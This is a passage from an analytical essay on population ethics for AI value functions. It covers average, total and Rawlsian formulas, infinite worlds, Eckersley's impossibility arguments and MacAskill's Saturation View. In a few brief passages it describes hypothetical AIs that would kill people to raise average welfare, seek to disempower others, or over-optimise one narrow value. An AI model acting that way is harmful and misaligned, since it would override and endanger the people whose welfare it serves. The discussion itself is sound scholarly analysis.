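where N₀ is the initial population, n its growth rate, ρ the rate at which the AI discounts the future, u(C) the utility of consumption, and M(t) the probability that humanity survives until time t. The "Millian" function leaves out population and maximises average utility. The "Rawlsian" function replaces consumption with that of whoever consumes least.

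An AI powerful enough to control population and redistribute consumption would produce a very different society under each formula. Growiec and Prettner expect the Benthamite AI to create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. The Millian AI would keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control to killing, and would ignore how consumption was distributed. The Rawlsian AI would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount. Even an AI designed to promote human welfare could therefore do great harm to many people if its formula for welfare differed from their own.

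These predictions come from the formulas, not from a simulation, and the one about killing depends on how the AI takes the average. The Millian function averages over the people alive at each moment, so killing unhappy people raises it. Averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives is less dangerous, because the victims still count and dying early usually makes their lives worse.

Growiec and Prettner did use simulations to ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Their utility function is

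u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ),

where θ measures aversion to risk. If θ is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling of 1 ÷ (θ − 1). If θ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling. In one comparison, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent. With θ at 1, the planner would accept a probability of immediate extinction of up to about 0.45. With θ at 1.5, the limit falls to about 0.0028. People who are already close to the ceiling have little to gain from more consumption, but extinction would still cost them everything. This ceiling applies to utility at each moment, so a longer future can still be worth more.

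### Why none of these formulas protects variety

Every world in the second table could consist of identical copies without losing any value. A short proof from Pareto and Anonymity shows why. Suppose a world contains a farmer at welfare 94, a violinist at 97 and a diver at 100. If the farmer and the violinist rise to 100 while their lives stay as different as before, the world is better by Pareto, since two people have gained and nobody has lost. A world of three identical divers, each at 100, has the same number of lives at each level of welfare as this improved world, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. The world of three divers is therefore better than the original world.

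The same reasoning applies to any number of lives and to every formula in the tables. The Rawlsian function doesn't fully satisfy Pareto, because it gives no weight to gains for anyone but the worst off, but it also ranks the divers higher, since the lowest level rises from 94 to 100. Views that penalise inequality give an extra reason to prefer copies, which are perfectly equal. Changing the average, the threshold or the ceiling can't help, because a formula that uses only welfare levels can't take into account whether two lives are alike.

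To rank the varied world higher, a theory must reject Pareto, Anonymity or the assumption that "better than" is transitive. Anonymity is the natural choice, because someone who values variety can agree that making the farmer and the violinist happier was an improvement but will deny that replacing them with divers makes no difference. They may also have to restrict Pareto, because the only way to raise the farmer's welfare to 100 might be to turn him into a diver. MacAskill's Saturation View keeps both principles only when the kinds of life being compared stay the same.

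### Large worlds

The alternatives to the sum may also differ from it less in practice than they do on paper. Because the average view violates separability, its verdicts depend on unaffected people, and there may be a great many of them. Tarsney and Thomas define the background population as the lives, counted at each level of welfare, that will exist whatever the agent does. Suppose there are Z of them, with average welfare *c*. If an option adds *n* people with total welfare T, the overall average becomes

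c + (T − cn) ÷ (n + Z).

When Z is far larger than *n*, the divisor is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on T − cn. A critical-level view uses the same formula, with the background average as the critical level.

On the average view, the ten people at 16 from the first table are better than the 600 at 1 if nobody else exists. But with a thousand background lives at an average of zero, adding the 600 raises the average to about 0.38, while adding the ten raises it to about 0.16. A background of 205 such lives is enough to reverse the ranking. The background average could also be negative, which Tarsney and Thomas think likely if most of those lives belong to small wild animals. Creating miserable lives can then count as an improvement, as long as they are less miserable than the average.

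Tarsney and Thomas prove the same convergence for variable-value views and show that several egalitarian views come to resemble the priority view. But one view, which ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight, gives badly wrong results. With enough background lives at welfare 100, it implies that adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

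The effect on priorities can be very large. In a numerical example, Tarsney and Thomas compare raising the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5 with raising humanity's chance of survival from a starting point of 50 per cent. If humanity survives, there will be 10¹⁷ future people with an average welfare of 2. Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much the chance of survival would have to rise to make up for the lost benefit to present people, assuming that the average view maximises expected average welfare.

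| View and background population | Rise in the chance of survival needed |
|---|---|
| Average, no background | 25 percentage points |
| Average, 10¹³ lives at an average of 0 | about 0.0125 percentage points |
| Average, 10²⁰ lives at an average of 0 | about 0.0000025 percentage points |
| Critical-level, with the level at 0 | 0.0000025 percentage points |

The figure of 10¹³ is a cautious estimate of the number of mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, reduced to reflect their short lives and small brains. The figure of 10²⁰ assumes a thousand alien civilisations, each as large as humanity's could become. Counting past mammals therefore makes survival much more important on the average view, but that view still differs from a critical-level view when a choice affects 10¹⁷ people. For decisions about settling other galaxies, full convergence requires counting aliens, which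 may not exist.

A supporter of the average view could tell agents to count only the people they can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two agents with the same theory and the same information could then work against each other. In their example, the earlier agent creates someone with welfare −1 instead of someone with welfare 0, only to influence a later agent's choice, and both agents would have preferred the same later choice without the worse life. But counting everyone leaves averagists open to manipulation. Totalists in the Andromeda galaxy could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send proof to averagists in the Milky Way, who would then start to act like totalists.

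A ceiling on the value of the whole universe has little effect for a similar reason. Suppose that value is T ÷ (T + 10³⁰), where T is total welfare, that the rest of the universe contains 10³⁰ units of welfare, and that humanity could add at most 10²⁴. Over that range the curve is almost a straight line, so half of the largest possible addition produces half of the possible gain in value, to within one part in a million. Someone with this value function would rank gambles over humanity's future almost exactly as a totalist does. If the ceiling instead applied to the difference humanity itself makes, the curve could still bend sharply.

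### Infinite populations

Adding up welfare does not work if the universe has infinitely many inhabitants. Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that current cosmology makes this likely, and that such a universe would contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Adding a finite amount of welfare to an infinite amount leaves it unchanged, so neither ending world hunger nor causing a famine would change total happiness or total unhappiness. The net total is undefined because it requires subtracting one infinity from another. The average and priority views face the same problem. Being unsure whether the universe is infinite does not help, because any real chance that it is makes the expected totals infinite too.

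One repair is to compare two worlds person by person and add up the differences. If a policy helps a million people and affects no one else, the differences have a finite sum. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an averagist in an infinite universe could likewise use the critical-level view outright. But comparing person by person gives no answer when two options differ for infinitely many people and the sum of the differences does not converge.

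Expansionism covers more of these cases by using the positions of lives in space and time. It starts at some point, adds up the value within a given distance, and lets the distance grow. One world is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead, whatever the starting point. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* compares two worlds with infinite welfare. In the first, happy lives occur throughout space at every time after some date. In the second, they occur throughout space at only one time. The first world's running total grows much faster.

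The drawback is that location now matters morally. Forethought points out that moving infinitely many utopian planets an inch closer together could outweigh adding any finite number of dystopias. Relativity creates another problem, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time separates two events, and so could disagree about which world is better. Wilkinson argues that a version of the theory built with tools from physics can give all observers the same answer.

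Another repair uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that adding one good life to an infinite total makes it larger. But some comparisons then depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice. For example, if successive generations have welfare 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the total is infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on that choice. One can rank two worlds only when every choice gives the same answer, but this leaves many pairs unranked. A bounded value function can avoid these sums by giving even an infinite population an ordinary finite value.

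Expected totals can be undefined even if every possible population is finite. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the value is 2ⁿ ÷ n, which counts as good when *n* is odd and bad when it is even. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

Adding the same terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. Any option with some chance of leading to such a game has none either. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the distant future plausibly supports a range of outcomes with the same problem. A totalist who relies on expected value alone could then never call one real option better than another. Wilkinson thinks a stronger rule for comparing gambles can save the total view. A bounded value function needs no such rule, because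 its expected value always exists.

### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Because so many formulas have problems, some researchers doubted that a powerful AI should use one. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level abilities, should not have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. He relied on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, one of which shows that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. These include the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, and the claim that one population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier. Principles that rule out all six produce a cycle in which each population is better than the one before and the first is better than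 the last.

Eckersley argued that training an AI on human judgments would not avoid the problem if the result was still a complete ranking. He proposed that an AI should be openly uncertain about which outcomes are better. The AI could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proved that at least two comparisons in the circle must then stay open, because transitivity would settle a single open one. It could instead give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the circle, so with *n* principles, at least one must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated.

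Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that a powerful agent certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disempower others, while one uncertain of its goal would do so only if those others threatened a wide range of goals.

One reply is to accept an unwelcome conclusion, as some defenders of the total view accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagreed so much about it. Another reply is to reject a premise, such as the claim that some fixed benefit is always large enough to outweigh a small loss to someone badly off. Forethought argues in a draft that the Saturation View avoids several of Arrhenius's conclusions by rejecting that claim.

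There is also the practical objection that an uncertain AI still has to act. If it averages over several value functions and maximises the result, it has a single value function again, and the theorems apply. If it always picks whichever of two options is more likely to be better, its choices can form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds. An AI offered these choices one at a time will trade C for B, B for A and A for C again. Eckersley suggested that it could do nothing, choose at random or ask for human supervision, and admitted that none of these is ideal. Asking a person at least leaves someone accountable for the decision, but that person has to choose between the same conflicting principles.

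## Making variety count: the Saturation View

A value function that uses only welfare levels has to favour copies of the best life, so one that favours variety must also use information about what the lives are like. William MacAskill's Saturation View, which he is developing with Christian Tarsney, uses that information to make each further experience of a familiar kind add less value than the one before. Forethought published the draft on 24 April 2026, and he and Tarsney plan to turn it into an academic paper. MacAskill offers the view to people who dislike what the total view implies about copies, the Repugnant Conclusion, tiny probabilities and infinite populations, rather than asking anyone to accept it outright.

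### From experiences to a single number

The view starts from value-bearers, meaning anything that can have a welfare level. These could be whole lives, single experiences, or events such as the satisfaction of a desire. MacAskill leans towards experiences. Each experience has a type, which covers qualities such as its emotional tone, its complexity and whether it is visual or tactile. The type doesn't include the experience's welfare level, so two experiences of the same type can differ in welfare.

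The more alike two types of experience are, the smaller the distance between them. Hearing a cello suite is presumably close to hearing a violin sonata and far from swimming in a cold lake. Together the types form a landscape, which MacAskill compares to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each experience sends current to the light above its hue and to the lights nearby.

An experience adds its full welfare to the "intensity" at its own type and a smaller share at nearby types. The share falls to zero at a distance called the experience's reach. Suppose the share falls in a straight line and the reach is 10. An experience with welfare 6 then adds 6 at its own type, 3 at a type 5 away, and nothing at a type 10 or more away. The intensity at any type *s* is the sum of these contributions,

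I⁺(s) = Σ uᵢ × σ(tᵢ, s),

where uᵢ is the welfare of good experience *i*, tᵢ is its type, and σ is the share that reaches *s*. Bad experiences go into a separate sum, I⁻(s), which uses the size of their negative welfare.

A saturation function φ converts intensity into "illumination". It starts at zero and keeps rising towards 1, but it flattens out and never gets there. The value of a world is its positive illumination minus its negative illumination, added up over the whole landscape:

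V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here μ measures the size of each region, and C(s) sets how much value is available at *s* when it is fully lit. The total available must be finite, and φ never exceeds 1, so there is a limit to how good or bad any world can be.

The Saturation View adds two conditions. Repeating a single type of experience, however often, must leave at least some fixed amount of value out of reach, and barely good experiences cannot achieve as much of the possible value as better ones can.

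MacAskill leaves open whether the distances rest on some independent notion of similarity. For now he treats them as mathematical structure that produces the rankings he wants. That is acceptable for a theory of value at an early stage, but it means no one can yet use the formula to tell whether a new kind of mind is a valuable addition or a near-duplicate.

### A model with nine types

The draft illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of experience. The central type contains only experiences with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, each of which adds intensity only to its own cell. The eight outer types contain all better or worse experiences. An experience of an outer type divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. Its welfare is split among six cells if its type is in the middle of an edge, and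 four if its type is in a corner. A cell with intensity *x* is worth x ÷ (x + 1), so the best possible world is worth just under 9.

Suppose a world has 18 units of welfare, all in the top edge type. Six cells receive 3 units each and are worth 0.75 each, so the world is worth 4.5. If the 18 units are instead split evenly between the top and bottom edge types, each cell in the top and bottom rows receives 1.5 units, and each cell in the middle row receives 1.5 from both types, or 3 in total. The six cells in the outer rows are then worth 0.6 each and the three in the middle row 0.75 each, so the world is worth 5.85.

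| How the welfare is distributed | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One edge type | 18 | 4.5 |
| Two opposite edge types | 18 | 5.85 |
| One edge type | 36 | 5.14 |
| One edge type | 234 | 5.85 |
| All eight outer types (4 in each corner type, 6 in each edge type) | 40 | 7.22 |

Doubling the welfare of the uniform world does less good than splitting the original 18 units between two types. To match the split, the uniform world would need thirteen times as much welfare. It could never match the world in the last row, because its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains.

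The view still satisfies versions of Pareto and Anonymity that hold types fixed. Under this version of Pareto, a world improves if someone gains, nobody loses and every value-bearer keeps its type. Under this version of Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of value-bearers at each combination of welfare and type.

### How many copies come first

The nine-type model saturates quickly, but MacAskill wants the full theory to agree with the total view in ordinary situations. He therefore suggests that φ should be almost a straight line until near-duplicates become extremely common. Getting halfway to the ceiling for one type might take 10³⁶ copies.

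In Forethought's follow-up post, MacAskill writes that on the Saturation View, a second blissful clone adds almost as much value as the first. He contrasts this with the idea, which Nick Bostrom examined and rejected in 2006, that exactly identical experiences count only once. Under that idea, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy with a background object in a different shade adds its full value, so the best future could consist of endless trivial variations. On the Saturation View, the exact copy and the altered one add about the same value, and both add less as their part of the landscape fills up.

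The drawback of saturating so slowly is that variety hardly matters until the population is enormous. If 10³⁶ copies are needed to get halfway to the ceiling, a million copies lose almost nothing to saturation, so a million copies at 100 still beat a million varied lives averaging 95. MacAskill's intuition about variety is supposed to apply to a "vast" population, but this version supports it only when the population is far larger than a million.

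How vast depends on how much better the best type is. Suppose one unit of resources buys 10 units of welfare from type A or 9 from type B, and that the two types are too far apart to affect each other. If the value of each region is x ÷ (x + S), where *x* is the welfare in it, spending one more unit on A adds

10 × S ÷ (x + S)²,

while the first unit spent on B adds 9 ÷ S. The two are equal when *x* is about 0.054 × S. If S is the welfare of 10³⁶ copies of A, a maximiser would therefore make about 5 × 10³⁴ copies before making a single B. The draft also suggests a curve that stays straight for longer,

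φ(x) = x ÷ (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10),

and with this one the switch comes only after about 1.6 × 10³⁶ copies. A civilisation with fewer resources than that would still build a monoculture. Lowering the threshold would bring variety in sooner, but would also make the value of a life depend more heavily on how many similar lives exist elsewhere.

Duration works like copying, because the formula doesn't depend on when an experience happens. A happy society that kept the same ways of life for a billion years would eventually add less and less value with each century. The formula also gives no weight to freedom. If a planner filled the landscape with minds that never chose anything for themselves, the result would score as high as a free society whose members had equally good experiences of the same types.

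### The Mere Addition Paradox

The view's main theoretical attraction is its treatment of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which derives the Repugnant Conclusion from two principles that seem hard to deny.

In world A, ten people have welfare 100. In world B, those ten have welfare 101, and there are a million more people at 0.001. The original ten are better off, and the added people have lives worth living, so B seems at least as good as A. MacAskill calls this principle Dominance Addition. In world C, all 1,000,010 people have welfare 0.01. Average welfare rises from about 0.002 in B to 0.01 in C, and everyone is now equal, so C seems better than B. This principle is called Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. If "better than" is transitive, C is better than A. The same steps work for any number of people with excellent lives.

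Someone who values variety can reject both principles in cases where the second world is less varied. MacAskill replaces them with versions in which everyone from the original world keeps the same type. In the nine-type model, the world of 40 units across all eight outer types is worth 7.22. Raising everyone's welfare and adding barely good experiences still makes this world better. But the levelling step is now impossible, because outer types have no experiences below 0.01, and moving everyone below that level would mean moving them all to the central type. A world with only central experiences is worth less than 1, even if it contains 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

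According to Forethought's draft, the model satisfies both restricted principles, but the one about equality has counterexamples. Suppose a thousand people of the top edge type are at welfare 11, and one person of the bottom edge type is at 18. Moving everyone to 12 raises the average and makes everyone equal, and nobody changes type. But the value of the bottom row falls from 2.25 to 2, while the thousand gains add less than 0.001 because the top of the grid is already close to saturation. The equality principle therefore needs to be narrower, covering levelling within one type but not between crowded and empty parts of the landscape. The model still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since any number of central experiences is worth less than 1.

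The view avoids several of Arrhenius's other impossibility theorems by rejecting their premise that some fixed benefit always outweighs a small loss to someone badly off. In a model world worth 8.9998, for example, no benefit, however large, can add more than 0.0002. MacAskill proposes a weaker premise, which applies only when the benefit goes to a part of the landscape that is not yet saturated.

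### Do barely good experiences cover little of the landscape?

The view avoids the paradox only if barely good experiences are kept in one cell. Suppose every type could have experiences at every level of welfare, and all types had the same reach. Then 40,000 experiences at 0.001, spread across the eight outer types in the right proportions, would produce the same intensities as the 40 units and the same value of 7.22. Twice as many would be better. Intensity is a sum of welfare, so without a special assumption, a few excellent experiences have the same value as many barely good ones with the same total welfare in each type.

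Under this assumption, which MacAskill calls "low-welfare confinement", the best world made only of barely good value-bearers is worth strictly less than the best world made only of better ones. He first defends it by arguing that the landscape represents only variety worth having, and that we may decide which variety counts by consulting our moral judgments, including the judgment that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. His second defence is that riding a bicycle can be only slightly pleasant, but creative insight and awe at the sublime arguably cannot, and few kinds of experience seem to exist only at the barely pleasant level.

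Several readers were not convinced. One commenter on Forethought's follow-up post suggested that the number of distinct experiences might be about 2 to the power of the number of neurons, in which case there could easily be 10²⁰ barely good lives different enough from one another to outweigh ten million excellent ones. Another found the assumption contrived. That objection is fair against the first defence, because a theory whose distances were chosen to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion gives no independent reason to reject that conclusion. The second defence is a claim about minds that could be false, especially for digital minds, whose designers might be able to produce endlessly different slight pleasures.

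Even if the assumption holds, it protects only futures that already cover much of the landscape. MacAskill thinks it might take trillions of trillions of kinds of life or experience to come close to the ceiling. So if each life can reach at most one part in 10²⁴ of the available value, ten billion excellent lives reach at most one part in 10¹⁴. If barely good lives could together reach one part in a trillion, a large enough number of them would be better than the ten billion excellent ones. This is close to Parfit's original case, and confinement does not rule it out.

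Lives with great highs and lows cause more trouble for the Saturation View. These "rollercoaster" lives, as Parfit called them, can include the whole range of joys even though pain cancels almost all the benefit. If the view assigns value to whole lives, barely good lives could be as varied as excellent ones. If it assigns value to experiences instead, a world of rollercoaster lives can be better than a world of excellent lives. MacAskill does not find that result repugnant and says he is commissioning research on whether most people do.

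A commenter on Forethought's announcement of the view took the objection further. If computations can be arbitrarily complex, a huge population could have experiences that were all unique, with the good in each life only just exceeding the bad. The commenter argued that the value of these lives would add up, so the view would imply the very repugnant conclusion. That goes too far, because the sum cannot exceed the finite total value available.

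But the formula handles a related case badly. Suppose a huge population's joys cover all eight outer types, while its pains are all of one corner type. As the population grows, the value of the joys approaches 9 and that of the pains approaches −4, so the world's value approaches 5. This happens even if everyone's pain slightly exceeds their joy, so that no one's life is worth living. In the full theory, one type of pain reaches only a tiny part of the landscape, so a world like this could be nearly as good as the best possible one.

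### Gambles

Like other value functions with a ceiling, the Saturation View limits what a small probability can be worth. If the ceiling is V_max, a guaranteed outcome B is better than any gamble that offers something good with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, whenever

p < V(B) ÷ V_max.

MacAskill claims that his view explains better than other bounded functions when to stop in the series of small trades used to defend fanaticism. The table follows such a series in the nine-type model. Each trade multiplies total welfare by ten and adds a further 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything.

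| Total welfare | Chance of getting it | Expected total welfare | Expected value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.222 |
| 400 | 0.999 | 399.6 | 8.771 |
| 4,000 | 0.998 | 3,992 | 8.960 |
| 40,000 | 0.997 | 39,880 | 8.971 |
| 400,000 | 0.996 | 398,402 | 8.964 |

A totalist accepts every trade, while someone who follows the model accepts the first three and refuses the fourth. By then every part of the grid is so bright that more welfare mostly adds to what is already abundant, and MacAskill thinks this justifies refusing.

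His explanation works well if the extra welfare comes from new copies, but less well if the same people's lives get ten times better at each step. The fourth trade would then improve everyone's prospects, but it would still be a bad trade under the model, because intensity depends on how much welfare a region contains, regardless of how many lives share it.

A reader of Forethought's summary asked why there should be a ceiling. A logarithm would also favour variety, because it rises more and more slowly, but it has no upper limit. The Repugnant Conclusion would therefore return, although the barely good population would have to be exponentially larger. The draft's answer is that there is only so much terrain to illuminate. But limited terrain limits the total only if the value of each part is also capped. Valuing variety requires diminishing returns to similar experiences, but a further argument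 is needed to show that their total value has a limit.

### Infinite worlds

The appendix defines value only for finite populations, but the definition is easy to extend by setting a region's illumination to 1 if it contains infinite positive welfare. Every infinite world then has a finite value, and expected values exist as usual.

In the nine-type model, infinitely many happy lives of the top edge type are worth 6. Adding 18 units of welfare in the bottom edge type raises the total value to 8.25, but on the total view both worlds contain the same infinite amount of welfare. The Saturation View can also handle single individuals with infinite welfare. Unlike expansionism, it does not depend on where lives are located. Distant populations matter only if their experiences resemble ours, whereas on the variable-value views that Tarsney and Thomas studied, their size and average welfare are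 enough to make them matter.

A reader on MacAskill's site objected that a large and varied enough universe would contain every possible kind of experience infinitely many times. On the Saturation View, each kind would then already contribute as much value as it could, so nothing anyone did could add more. MacAskill concedes in the draft that we may well live in such a universe, and that it is hard to see which kinds of experience we could be the first to bring about.

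One response is to accept this and say that a world with every region fully lit is perfect, at least on its positive side. MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers instead. In the model, a cell with infinite intensity ω is worth ω ÷ (ω + 1), which is less than 1 by an infinitely small amount. Adding one unit of welfare raises the cell's value by

1 ÷ ((ω + 1)(ω + 2)),

which is also infinitely small, but greater than zero. A good life therefore still makes the world better. MacAskill argues that the arbitrary choice involved in hyperreal methods matters here only for breaking ties, because ordinary numbers settle the ranking whenever two worlds differ in how much of the landscape they light.

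But if the universe is saturated, every decision we face is a tie of this kind. If one type has intensity ω and another has 2ω, a unit of welfare is worth about four times as much in the first as in the second, because the slope of the curve falls with the square of the intensity. Which of two infinite populations counts as twice as large can depend on the arbitrary choice. The ranking of the actions available to people might then be insecure, even though the ranking of whole universes would be secure.

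If someone is uncertain and gives any ordinary probability to a universe with dark regions, that possibility outweighs all the infinitely small differences, so they would in effect act as if the universe were not saturated. This lets the view guide ordinary decisions, but only by disregarding the kind of universe that current cosmology makes likely.

### Suffering

MacAskill regards suffering as the strongest argument against his view, and he considers three ways of dealing with it.

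One is to let good experiences saturate while adding up bad ones as the total view does. Suffering then never counts for less, but it can easily outweigh everything else. In the nine-type model, 10,000 experiences at −0.001 would be enough to outweigh the best possible world, which is worth less than 9. Fanaticism also returns. A billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss, if the bliss came with a one-in-Graham's-number chance of some vast population of barely bad lives. (Graham's number is far too large to write out in ordinary notation.)

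Another option is to treat good and bad symmetrically, as the formula does by default. The last is to make suffering saturate too, but at a lower floor, so that the worst world is further below zero than the best world is above it. If the model's floor were −90 instead of −9, nothing could outweigh suffering that took a world more than a tenth of the way from zero to that floor. MacAskill is unsure whether that is a flaw or an advantage.

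With any floor, suffering counts for less once similar suffering is plentiful. Suppose a world in the symmetric model already contains 1,800 units of suffering, all of one edge type. Adding another 18 units lowers its value by only 0.0002, whereas the same 18 units would lower the value of a world with no suffering by 4.5. If the first world contains nothing good, adding one pleasant experience at 0.001 raises its value by about 0.001. Adding the 18 units of suffering and the slight pleasure together therefore counts as an improvement.

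MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. He thinks slow saturation and an astronomically low floor would confine it to strange cases in which our intuitions may be unreliable. One commenter suspected that the view would still make factory farming seem less bad than many people think. If it takes 10³⁶ similar experiences to get halfway to the floor, farms on Earth don't raise this problem, because even the trillionth suffering chicken counts almost fully. But this reply depends on a number that nobody knows how to establish. It also depends on similar suffering being rare elsewhere in the universe, even though that makes no difference to how bad the torment is for the victim.

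People also disagree about whether varied suffering is worse. MacAskill compares a hell in which everyone undergoes a distinctive torture with one that contains only copies of the worst-off person from the first. He weakly judges the varied hell to be worse, but some readers disagreed. For them, he suggests treating all bad experiences as a single type that affects the whole landscape. This variant also deals with the population whose varied joys mask identical pains, since the pains would lower the value of all nine cells and bring the world's value down towards 0. But it also means that additional suffering counts for little in more cases, because even an entirely new kind of torment would add little badness wherever any kind of suffering was plentiful.

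*The Reified Referent*, a critical essay on the view, raises the further worry that a civilisation pursuing variety might widen the gap between its best and worst experiences, and so risk more severe suffering. The formula does not directly reward a wider gap, because welfare is not part of an experience's type and severe suffering counts against a world. But it protects less against this risk where suffering is already widespread, because new lows would then reduce the world's value only slightly, while new highs could still increase it by adding new types of experience.

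### Novel pleasures and unequal lives

Under the Saturation View, small new pleasures can also outweigh large familiar ones. A reader of Forethought's summary imagined a world in which many people have already enjoyed one kind of perfect bliss, but no one has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it. The reader argued that giving one person an M&M could then be better than giving that bliss to infinitely many people whose lives are not worth living.

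The nine-type model supports the part about bliss. If the top edge type already contains 18 million units of welfare, adding more welfare of that type can increase value by at most about 0.000002. A single pleasure at 0.01 in the empty bottom edge type adds about 0.005, so it is better than any further amount of the familiar bliss. Rescuing people from miserable lives adds value of its own in the model, unless their kind of misery is also saturated.

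MacAskill can again reply that such extreme saturation would require astronomical numbers of near-copies. The reply is weaker here than for decisions today, because a civilisation with digital minds could make that many. Someone in that civilisation who had to choose between one novelty and a great deal of ordinary happiness for others would actually face the reader's case.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a similar worry about equality. Suppose a billion people live equally good, medium-quality lives, and some extra resources become available. The view seems to recommend giving everything to one or a few people, because the world has plenty of medium-good lives and no "wealthy tycoon". In Forethought's follow-up post, MacAskill accepts that the view can recommend this. But he points out that welfare is not part of type, so making someone richer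 or happier does not by itself create variety. The tycoon's life would have to be different in kind. He compares this to valuing art, which can also imply that an unequal world with great art is better than an equal world with none.

MacAskill adds that inequality of welfare is never good when variety is held fixed. That is right among people of the same type. But if holding variety fixed means only that nobody changes type, the claim is false for the thousand people with welfare 11 and the unusual person with welfare 18. Moving everyone to 12 made that world worse, even though it equalized welfare and raised the total.

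The draft acknowledges that, if value is assigned to whole lives, the view favours helping people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even when those with common lives are worse off and would gain more. This is a major reason MacAskill prefers to count experiences. An eccentric and an accountant may live very differently and still enjoy many of the same things, such as a good meal or a joke with a friend, so counting experiences removes much of the bias. The view would still favour anyone whose experiences are rare, and a future with many kinds of digital mind would contain far more such beings than the present does.

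## Several goods and the danger of optimising only one

The Saturation View gives weight to variety, but it still treats welfare as the only source of a future's value. Pluralists think that welfare, or pleasure, is one good among several, along with others such as freedom, knowledge, friendship and beauty. On their view, a simple sum of welfare works tolerably well today only because these goods usually occur together, and a civilisation that can design minds could produce some of them without the others.

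### Pleasure without a life

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), lets a customer choose two years of experiences at a time from a catalogue. She then has them while floating in a tank, unaware that they aren't real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to write a great novel, not just feel as if they had. They also want to be brave or kind, and a body in a tank is neither. Finally, they want contact with a world that nobody designed for them.

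Part of this reluctance may be a preference for whatever life one already has. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about the life outside, a little under half chose to stay. But the rest chose to give up a familiar life for an unknown one, apparently because it was real, which is hard to explain if they cared only about pleasure.

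Maximising pleasure might not even produce a future full of experience machines, which would at least contain people with long and eventful, if imaginary, lives. Totalists often describe their ideal as an enormous number of happy lives. Today that aim coincides with maximising pleasure, because the only beings that feel pleasure are ones with lives to lead. But future engineers could simulate just the few seconds in which a man proposes and his girlfriend says yes, and run them in a loop. That would probably yield more pleasure per unit of computation than simulating the years of courtship as well. Maximising pleasure might also leave people without company, because relationships take extra computation to simulate. If each of a thousand simulated people has to keep a model of every other, the computers must run 999,000 such models, while a thousand people simulated alone need none.

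A totalist can reply that consciousness may require memories, beliefs and plans, in which case the loop would contain no pleasure. That is possible, but the value of the future would then depend on a claim about minds that nobody has established. And anyone who is relieved that the loop would contain no pleasure must care about something besides pleasure.

Some totalists will accept the loop. Others can reply that the total view adds up welfare, which need not be pleasure. On an objective list theory, a looped moment may contain very little welfare because it includes no achievement or friendship. This seems to me the totalist's best reply, but someone still has to say how pleasure, achievement and friendship combine within each life, and a maximiser would exploit any mistake in the answer.

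### Fragile value

In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that losing just one component of human values could make the future almost worthless. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* summarises his two best-known examples. A powerful AI whose goals left out boredom might repeat one excellent experience for ever, and one whose goals left out consciousness might build a busy civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

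The essay belongs to Yudkowsky's series on Fun Theory, which asks what kind of life would stay worth living for a very long time. His answer includes new things to learn, challenges that grow with a person's abilities, and choices that make a real difference. He worried that kindly superintelligences could spoil a future by doing everything important themselves, even if the people in it were happy.

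How much a future loses when one good is missing depends on whether other goods can replace it. Suppose a civilisation has 10 units of resources to divide among happiness, freedom and variety, and write *h*, *f* and *v* for the amounts it spends on each. If every good is essential, value might be the product,

V = h × f × v.

If the goods can partly replace one another, it might be the sum of their square roots,

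V = √h + √f + √v.

Both formulas favour an equal division, but they differ greatly about the alternatives.

| Happiness, freedom, variety | Product | Per cent of best | Sum of roots | Per cent of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 37.0 | 100 | 5.48 | 100 |
| 5, 2.5, 2.5 | 31.3 | 84 | 5.40 | 99 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 8.0 | 22 | 4.83 | 88 |
| 9.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.76 | 69 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 58 |

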